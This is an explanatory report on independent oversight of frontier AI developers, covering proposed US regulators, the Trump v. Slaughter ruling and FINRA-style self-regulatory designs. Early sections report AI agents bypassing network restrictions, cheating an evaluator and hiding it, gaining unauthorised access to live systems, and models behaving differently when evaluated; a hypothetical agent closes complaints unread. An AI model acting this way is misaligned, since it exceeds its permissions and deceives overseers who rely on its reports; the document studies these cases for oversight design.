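# Independent Oversight Institutions for AI Alignment: Designs, Proposals and Evidence

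## What independent oversight of AI alignment means

Independent oversight of AI alignment means that institutions outside the companies building advanced AI check whether those companies' systems behave as intended. These companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts their number at roughly five. In American usage, "frontier developers" mostly means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, though Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models. Auditors, drug regulators and nuclear inspectors do comparable work in older industries. Most of the institutions for overseeing AI are new or exist only as proposals.

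### Alignment, and what an overseer could examine

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims, and keeps to the limits, that its developers or society intend. Suppose a shop assigns customer complaints to an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) and tells it to reduce the number still open. The agent might settle the complaints, or it might mark them all as closed without reading them, which would reduce the number faster. An owner who checked only that number would be satisfied in both cases. An agent that closes complaints unread may be competent, but it is not pursuing what the shop wanted.

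Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes this account from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up.

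Misalignment is one of several dangers that prompt calls for AI oversight. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarized by the Center for American Progress, lists it under malfunctions, separate from misuse and systemic risks. A model that helps a criminal break into a bank when asked is an example of misuse, which requires different tests from misalignment.

An overseer of alignment could begin with the developer's written statement of how a model should behave, and ask whether it is precise enough to test. The overseer could then examine the test results and logs offered as evidence that the model behaves that way, along with the tests themselves, because a weak test would pass any model. This evidence is extensive and mostly private. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which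 its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. The evidence can also mislead, because recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

A developer's internal use of a model before release deserves separate scrutiny. The OpenAI episode took place entirely during internal training and evaluation, so an overseer who inspected only finished products would have had nothing to inspect until it was over.

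People decide whether to train a model, release it or stop, and they can overrule a bad test result. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record, before acting, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. They would start the record well before release, which they describe as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. An earlier one is which incidents to class as minor.

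### The functions of an oversight body

An oversight body is any institution outside a developer's management that examines its systems or decisions and reports on them, sets rules for them, or can correct them. This definition covers both a government agency that can impose fines and a research group that can only publish. These bodies differ in their functions, which can include setting standards, examining systems or companies against them, investigating incidents, settling disputes (such as over a contested finding), and enforcing compliance.

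One institution need not do all of this, and American civil aviation divides the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and can fine an airline or ground a fleet. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates airliner crashes. It can only recommend rule changes, which the FAA may decline. The agencies are separate because a crash may trace back to a rule the FAA wrote or a design it approved, and the FAA would then be investigating itself. The board also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. The FAA authorises manufacturers' own employees to do much of the routine examining on its behalf.

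Medical device regulation in the US, by contrast, combines several oversight functions in one agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices before sale, runs a database of adverse events, and can issue recalls or withdraw permission to sell. Rost, who rated six arrangements for governing AI, rated the FDA's regime for AI-enabled devices "strong" on accountability. These are one analyst's ratings, but they suggest that concentrating functions in one agency is not a defect in itself.

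When different bodies hold the functions, the links between them matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that in frontier AI, different bodies already hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. Companies build the systems and make decisions about them, evaluators can examine the systems and issue warnings, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

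### Independence and capture

Independence is freedom from control by those with a stake in the overseer's findings. Financial independence means that no one with such a stake can cut off the overseer's funding or use payment to influence it. Decisional independence means that no interested party can alter, delay or suppress its conclusions. Political independence means protection from the government of the day, which may want a favoured company cleared or a disfavoured one punished.

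*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) uses "decisional" in a stronger sense, in which a body has decisional independence only if it can bind the company and oblige it to respond publicly to recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 and which rules on whether posts on its platforms stay up. Their definition makes power part of independence, but it seems clearer to keep the two separate, since an overseer can be free to reach any conclusion and have no means of acting on it.

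An overseer can have one of the three sides of independence and lack another. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is financially dependent, but its contract may guarantee the right to publish whatever it finds. A research group funded by charitable grants takes no money from developers and no orders from ministers, but if it has agreed to let the developer approve its report, its conclusions are not fully its own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's unit for testing advanced models, is part of the government and does not depend on developers for its budget. However, its officials now report informally to an office of the White House, according to an Associated Press story carried as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The story gives the unit's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards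 for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Political independence is currently hard to secure in Washington. An executive order from the White House (2025) required all agencies, including "so-called independent agencies", to submit significant regulations for White House review before publishing them. A new AI commission with the traditional protections would presumably be subject to the same order.

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees, or of a political faction, instead of its mandate. Weak independence makes capture easier but does not guarantee it, since an auditor paid by the company it audits may still write a damning report. Capture can also occur despite formal independence. A regulator with secure funding and full legal protection may be lenient toward an industry that its staff came from and hope to return to.

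### The argument for outside oversight

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else does, and they gain from lenient findings. A failed test can delay a product or require expensive repairs, and the people who judge whether a result counts as a failure work for the company that would bear those costs. In a letter to the US Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and a coalition of other organisations wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into whether companies follow best practices or even their own commitments. They asked for mandatory, independent audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the present arrangement requires everyone else to rely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

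Developers sometimes have an incentive to raise alarms rather than reassure. An analyst quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said the laboratories are raising alarms for good reasons but also have economic incentives to trumpet what their models can do. On that view, a developer's warnings need checking as much as its assurances.

Developers know more about their systems than outsiders do, but they still miss things. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. The episode supports the claim that self-checking sometimes fails, which is an argument for outside review. But it is weak evidence that outsiders would do better, because an outsider with less data and less familiarity might have made little of the same traffic.

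Competition between laboratories is a separate argument for independent oversight. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that the pace of improvement was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. A body with authority over all of them could hold them to one limit, but an auditor who only writes reports could not. Anyone persuaded mainly by this argument will therefore want a stronger institution than someone worried mainly about biased test results.

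People who accept the case for outside checks still disagree about who should carry them out. Some want a public regulator with statutory powers. Others prefer a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American stockbrokers. Government could instead license private experts, usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess developers against set criteria. Companies can also set up their own overseers, such as a trust, a board committee or an auditor under contract. A fifth option is an international body, for which nuclear inspection is the usual model.

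Sceptics would rely on existing law, liability and voluntary commitments rather than create a new body. Some support for self-regulation comes from people with similar views. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September a positive step in many ways, but listed questions it left open.

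The choice matters even for the narrow job of assessment. One developer's policy blueprint assumes a new market of private assessors. In its comments on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, with about five laboratories to cover.

### What a design must specify

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) provides a rubric for grading a country's AI policy on 25 criteria, with each part of a criterion marked from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). The sixth criterion covers whether a dedicated body exists, its independence, legal authority, funding and expertise, and its coordination with other agencies. Access and appeal are covered elsewhere in the framework. Regrouped, these requirements form a checklist of six items that the designers of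 any oversight body have to settle. The table compares the rubric's requirements with the minimum that Yoshino and Lemos would require of a body overseeing an AI company.

| Item | What designers must settle | High marks from Prabhakar and colleagues | Minimum for Yoshino and Lemos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Which developers, systems and functions the body covers | A dedicated body with a clear primary mandate | A defined but adaptable remit and a duty to act |
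| Composition | Who serves, who appoints them, who can remove them | Required technical, legal and ethical expertise | Fixed, staggered terms; removal only for cause; global representation |
| Funding | Who pays, and whether the payer can stop | Substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funds | Irrevocable funding |
| Access | Which models, records and staff the body can see, and when | Enough for reviewers to do the work | Not on their list |
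| Powers | What the body can do after a bad finding | Rule-making, broad investigation, direct enforcement | A clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public company response to both |
| Accountability | Who checks the overseer, and how others can challenge it | Independent oversight and a route for complaint or appeal | Published, reasoned decisions |

The access row doesn't contain much in either column, which is a problem because an overseer who cannot see the model or its records has little evidence about its alignment.

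The term "mandate" also covers whom the body works for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on private verifiers, addresses this before access or funding. Reports for the developer's engineers, a regulator or the public would differ in content and in who may read them.

Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, breaks accountability into three conditions: others can observe what an actor does, a competent body can make the actor justify it, and that body can impose consequences. A developer should be accountable to its overseer in this sense, and the overseer should also be accountable to somebody, or it becomes another powerful institution that nobody checks.

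The rubric is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. It grades policy on paper and does not measure results. By default, each of its five categories carries a fifth of the total, and the criterion on institutions is one of six in its category, so it carries one-thirtieth. A country that dropped from 5 to 1 on that criterion would lose only about 0.13 of a point overall. The rubric also scores independence and legal authority together, so a body with secure independence but no clear powers cannot score above 3. Designers need to know which of the two is missing, and the combined score does not show this.

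### Who checks frontier developers in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is a binding statute that has imposed duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, with additional duties for models that pose systemic risk. The EU's AI Office, the European Commission and national institutions divide enforcement among themselves. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Britain has no general AI regulator, but its AI Security Institute researches and evaluates advanced systems. Prabhakar and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-August 2026, found no comprehensive federal AI statute in the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

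In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that no independent auditors verified AI developers' safety claims and that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong (*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*). She has since co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would set national audit standards to avoid rules that vary by state (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

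Federal testing depends on developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to draft a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Axios reported that the order gave CAISI no role. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

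The rest depends on the companies' promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The six signatories of the September accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

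## A public regulator: commissions, departments and offices

### The case for a government body

Most American oversight of frontier AI depends on the developers' consent. A regulator with statutory powers would not need their consent, because a law binds every developer within the country's jurisdiction, including one that would refuse an audit. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued for such a law in her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that "no industry gets to police itself."

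Government can also compel developers to hand over evidence. For alignment, this is probably the strongest argument for a public regulator, because most of the evidence is private and an evaluator that relies on voluntary access sees only what the developer chooses to show.

OpenAI makes a different argument, based on the federal government's capabilities. In its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it lists assets that only the federal government has, including classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. It adds in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state could fully replicate the expertise, resources and access that testing requires. These assets help more with misuse than with alignment. Classified knowledge of nerve agents is useful for testing whether a model can help make one, but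 a tester checking whether a model hides its mistakes mainly needs the developer's records.

Another argument for a public regulator is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. OpenAI writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also object to leaving control with companies. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office described their aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". OpenAI and Sanders agree on little else. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which would spare the company from complying with several sets of rules at once.

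In its August 2026 framework, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) adds an argument that might persuade people who distrust regulators. It says the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, and Congress declines to create a regulator, officials will still decide which models can be released, but without published standards.

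### Proposals for a US body

In September, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, sketched a five-member commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agency like the nuclear or energy commissions. Both of those commissions have five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for staggered five-year terms. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

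ARI would let Congress choose the agency, and OpenAI would build up CAISI. The most recent proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which Jacobs released in outline on 19 November with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat.

| Proposal | Who would lead | Appointment and removal | What the body would oversee |
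|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Five members, including a chair | No appointment method given; removal only for cause if the Constitution allows it, otherwise a presidential promise | AI companies, through rules, investigations, required reports and civil penalties |
| Sanders and Casar's department | A cabinet-level head, with an expert advisory board | Not in their summary; cabinet secretaries need Senate confirmation and serve at the president's pleasure | Frontier systems at every stage of their life |
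| ARI's framework | No named head; the Commerce Department alone, or several agencies | Not specified | Developers with a training run of at least 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in yearly training costs |
| SAFE AI Act | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Frontier models |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI's director, under the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official | Not specified | The most capable models, before public release |

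Sunstein prefers five members to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. His commission would have to report on risks within 90 days of its creation, and it could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He calls all of this tentative and has not decided whether the commission should license AI companies. Licensing is a major open question because without it, a developer could release a model first and answer for any breach of the rules later, unless the commission issued an emergency order.

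Sanders and Casar go much further. They would pause advanced AI development until their proposed department had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. One of the sponsors' examples, subverting shutdown commands, is an alignment problem.

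The bill defines superintelligence too broadly, including any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could plausibly argue that models already on sale fit this definition, and the department's duties include supervising the destruction of superintelligence. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

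ARI gives the most detailed plan for examinations. Its examiners would check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework (compliance) and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards (adequacy). Accredited private firms might eventually help judge compliance, but only the government could judge adequacy, because that judgment would inform the next set of standards.

Each developer's framework would have to cover five areas of risk, one of which, autonomy, includes misalignment and loss of control. Congress would write the five areas into the statute, so a regulator could add areas but not remove any of the five. The minimum level of safety could rise from one cycle to the next but could not fall.

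Under ARI's proposal, federal teams would test the models, and a separate team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, would inspect the developer's practices. ARI wants both because testing can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing about it, while an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran its tests.

ARI would also let senior officials halt dangerous activity for 72 hours. The order would then lapse unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

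OpenAI's plan gives the government less authority. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the requirement therefore binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to do the evaluations. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments.

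The institute also worries that the country might for a time have neither state law nor the evaluation methods and certified assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on. Congress could override state law in one vote, but the methods and assessors would take years to build.

The two plans also differ on how to oversee a developer's internal use of its models. ARI's plan counts internal use as deployment, so its standards and examinations would apply. The mandatory evaluation in OpenAI's plan comes just before public release, so it would not have covered the company's own agent incidents of 2026. OpenAI's plan would have private assessors, certified by CAISI, review internal use periodically.

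The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties, an outside check on AI companies' work and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. They are still taking comments on the text, so these provisions could change.

Many of these plans would place oversight in the Commerce Department. The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have the commerce secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also put its office in Commerce, as would an earlier Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, from the Congress that ended in January 2025.

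The choice is convenient, since CAISI's testers already work there, but the department's main job is to promote American business. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had likewise combined promotion with regulation, in its case of nuclear power, and gave the regulatory work to a new body.

### Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, Congress's standard way to protect a regulator from the president was to put a commission in charge and allow the president to dismiss its members only for cause. For the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, cause meant "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

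Early in his second term, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statutory grounds for removal and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

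Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that officials who carry out the laws use the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. He considered the FTC executive because it writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies, decides cases against them in-house, and sues in federal court for penalties and other relief.

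Sunstein's commission would write binding rules, investigate companies and impose civil penalties. It is hard to see how a court could treat it differently, and Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make it independent.

Supporters of a public regulator want it to answer to voters, but the ruling makes that goal an argument against the regulator's independence. According to Roberts, a regulator can answer to voters only through the president, and commissions outside presidential control often become more subservient to Congress. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said the decision would disrupt agencies that Congress had designed to rely on nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

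Both sides have a point about AI. A commission that could halt an industry should answer to someone with an electoral mandate. But whether a model deceived its testers is a question of fact, and a president has no more right than a company to decide it.

The known exceptions are narrow. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, relying on the country's long tradition of independent monetary policy (DLA Piper, 2026). Congress could not use this exception by giving the Federal Reserve responsibility for AI, because the Court added that Congress may not give it regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (quoted in Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, 2026). The Court also left open whether judges on specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court keep their protection.

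A passing remark in *Slaughter* may be more useful for AI oversight. Roberts noted that some offices Congress creates have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as helping Congress make laws. A body that only examined AI models and published its findings might therefore keep its protection. The Court did not decide the point, and Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join that part of the opinion.

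The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, already works roughly this way. Its head serves a fifteen-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. An AI examiner modeled on it would depend on Congress and could not write rules or impose fines. So an American public overseer can have strong powers or perhaps protection from the president, but probably not both.

### Substitutes for removal protection

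Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important. It would make a dismissal more politically damaging, at least while the public was paying attention, but it would not bind the next president. The presidents whose promise would be most valuable are also the least likely to make it or keep it. Trump has resisted recent calls for more AI oversight, as Cappelletti reported, and in 2025 he disregarded a statutory restriction.

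Congress could still write the protection into law and let the courts strike it out. In earlier cases the Court removed the offending clause and left the rest of the statute standing, so the attempt would probably leave the commission intact but achieve nothing.

Staggered terms and multi-member boards protect regulators from presidential control less than they appear to. The FTC had five commissioners, staggered seven-year terms and a limit of three members from one party (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026), but Slaughter still lost her seat. A fixed term now limits how long a member can serve without guaranteeing any minimum. The party limit stops a president from appointing a fourth member of their own party, but it does not require the president to keep anyone from another party. Slaughter cited multi-member bodies from the 1790s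 as precedents, and the Court answered that presidents could dismiss those members too.

A board still has the advantages in deliberation that Sunstein claims for it. A president can dismiss a commissioner without the Senate but still needs its consent for a permanent replacement. This makes it somewhat harder to install a compliant regulator, but does much less to stop a president who wants no regulator at all. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and could not decide cases.

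The effect of an empty board on AI would depend on whether developers need the regulator's approval before a release. If they do, as Sanders and Casar propose, an empty board stops releases and the companies will press the president to fill it. If releases go ahead unless the regulator blocks them, an empty board lets every release proceed. OpenAI's deadline has the same defect, since an administration could make the evaluation ineffective by understaffing CAISI.

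Courts offer another kind of protection, because no president can dismiss judges. Sunstein would allow courts to review the commission's rules and penalties, and ARI would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm before a court upheld an emergency order. These provisions would help a company that a hostile administration had singled out. They would do much less to prevent leniency, because the executive decides how aggressively to pursue violators, a principle that the Supreme Court repeated in *Slaughter*. A favoured company could go unpunished, and nobody would have strong grounds to sue.

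The ruling may also apply to staff. Gillian Metzger, a professor of administrative law at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The law firm Jones Day reads the decision as leaving that question open, along with the status of "inferior officers", who work under more senior appointees. If Metzger is right, an engineer who writes an unwelcome evaluation will be as easy to dismiss as a commissioner.

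If the question stays open, the head of a CAISI with limited duties might be easier to protect from at-will removal than the members of a powerful commission. A director whom the commerce secretary appoints and supervises would probably count as an inferior officer. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court described an exception to at-will removal for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A director who only tested models might fit that description, but one who also set standards and certified private assessors, as OpenAI wants, would fit it less well.

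The ruling does not apply to state regulators, since it concerns the president's control of federal officers. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California implements its law to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

But ARI objects that these laws require developers to publish safety frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. Governors can pressure state officials much as presidents pressure federal ones. Congress can also override state law. DLA Piper notes that the draft Great American AI Act could displace several state laws on AI developers, including three aimed at frontier developers. OpenAI wants such an override, while ARI and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. A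 state regulator's independence from the president would therefore end if Congress passed an override and the president signed it.

### Public bodies already at work

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and FedScoop reported in 2026 that Congress had still not formally authorised it. A commerce secretary can redirect CAISI by announcement, much as Lutnick renamed it. The Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in law, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from the bill's Democratic co-author. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would remain part of the administration because the secretary would appoint its director.

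Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis either, and it can test only what developers agree to show it. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers set its mandate and can change it. In February 2025, fifteen months after its launch, they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and took bias and freedom of speech out of its work. Alignment remained part of its work, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

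The British institute and CAISI have the same legal weakness, but CAISI has stopped publishing its research while the British institute has continued to evaluate models. The difference seems to come from what ministers and officials wanted, which an overseer can't count on after an election.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and uses powers that the AI Act gives to the Commission. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers'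 duties did, so there is little experience by which to judge them.

The Office is no more independent of the Commission than CAISI is of the commerce secretary. The AI Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, is meant to make up for this. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The Commission can then open an evaluation but does not have to.

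*Slaughter* may still permit a similar division in the United States, in which protected experts investigate and inform, and political officials decide. A weakness of the European version is that the Commission selects the panel's members and could choose less outspoken ones next time.

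## A self-regulatory body supervised by government

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has had no reliable way to protect the leaders of a powerful federal regulator from dismissal. It could instead assign day-to-day regulation to a private body, whose board members are not federal officials, and have a government agency supervise it. The United States has regulated stockbrokers this way since the 1930s. In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a similar self-regulatory organization for frontier AI, and the Treasury secretary reportedly helped develop another such plan.

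### How FINRA and the SEC divide the work

Brokerage firms must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to trade securities for the American public, so a firm can escape its rules only by leaving the business. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how FINRA operates and recommends it as a model for AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it.

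FINRA drafts the rules, which cover fraud, record-keeping, employee supervision and much else. It submits major changes to the SEC, which takes public comments and then approves or rejects them, often within a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also add to the rules or delete from them on its own.

FINRA's examiners then check whether members obey the rules. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

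The arrangement has failed at times. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, was responsible for policing them. The SEC responded by requiring changes to the association's board, including seats for the public.

### The proposals of 2026

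Thomas published his proposal in April, while he was a student at Harvard Law School. He argued that competition prevents developers from being careful, because a company that tests its models for longer releases them later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Rivals could agree to slow down together, but the agreement might break antitrust law. Congress could exempt safety rules from antitrust law and make them binding on every frontier developer, so that no company would lose business to a less careful rival. He suggested giving the work to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which every major American developer except xAI belonged.

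*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in June Google published a white paper that adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". Google would apply the rules to foreign models too. It wants each country to eventually test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, made the idea prominent on 14 July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a standards body that would test models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It could also look for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails, which are alignment problems. The developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body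 could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers. Hassabis told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year.

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). According to unnamed people cited in the report, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet done so. The administration had recently used export controls against two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to change one of its models before release. Both companies thought these actions excessive. The plan would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, a larger role in setting the standards.

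| Proposal | Supervisor | Which developers it covers | Who pays | Must a model pass before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | A new federal agency | Those above thresholds that could include computing power, revenue and research spending | Developers, through fees | Yes, under the body's rules |
| Hassabis, July | The federal government; no agency named | Those whose models reach set scores on capability benchmarks | Mostly industry | Not at first; review is voluntary, up to 30 days before release |
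| Plan reportedly developed with Bessent, July | The SEC | Not reported | Undecided or unreported | Not reported |
| Thomas, July | An agency built from CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Those with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations | Providers of computing power, through a levy | Yes, including models for internal use only |

The administration's plan became a draft executive order, which circulated internally among officials before it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI developers liable for what they build, as FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) reported. Liability can coexist with an SRO, since customers can still bring claims against stockbrokers,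 whom an SRO oversees. But a developer that had passed an official body's tests would probably cite the results in its defence, and Bessent did not want the government to become a "liability shield".

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord instead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning their commitments into law. For the present, the country "will stick to a self-regulatory framework", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord has no compulsory membership and no agency that approves the rules, so it is not an SRO, and as of December 2026 the United States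 has no SRO for AI.

### Thomas's design

Thomas's July article specifies many details that the other proposals leave open. The membership threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would cover only a handful of models now on the market. He concedes that it measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, so the supervisor would eventually replace it with a capability test. Members would have no say in the threshold, because established companies could otherwise set it to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate a company that had clearly organized its activities to stay below the threshold.

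In April Thomas wanted a new supervising agency. By July he preferred to split CAISI and build the agency from its model-testing staff, partly because a wholly new one could take years to set up. He rejects the SEC as supervisor because, although it knows how to supervise SROs, it cannot evaluate a model for biological threats. Congress has given other agencies similar roles over the electricity grid and horse racing, so Fortune (2026) is mistaken in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them.

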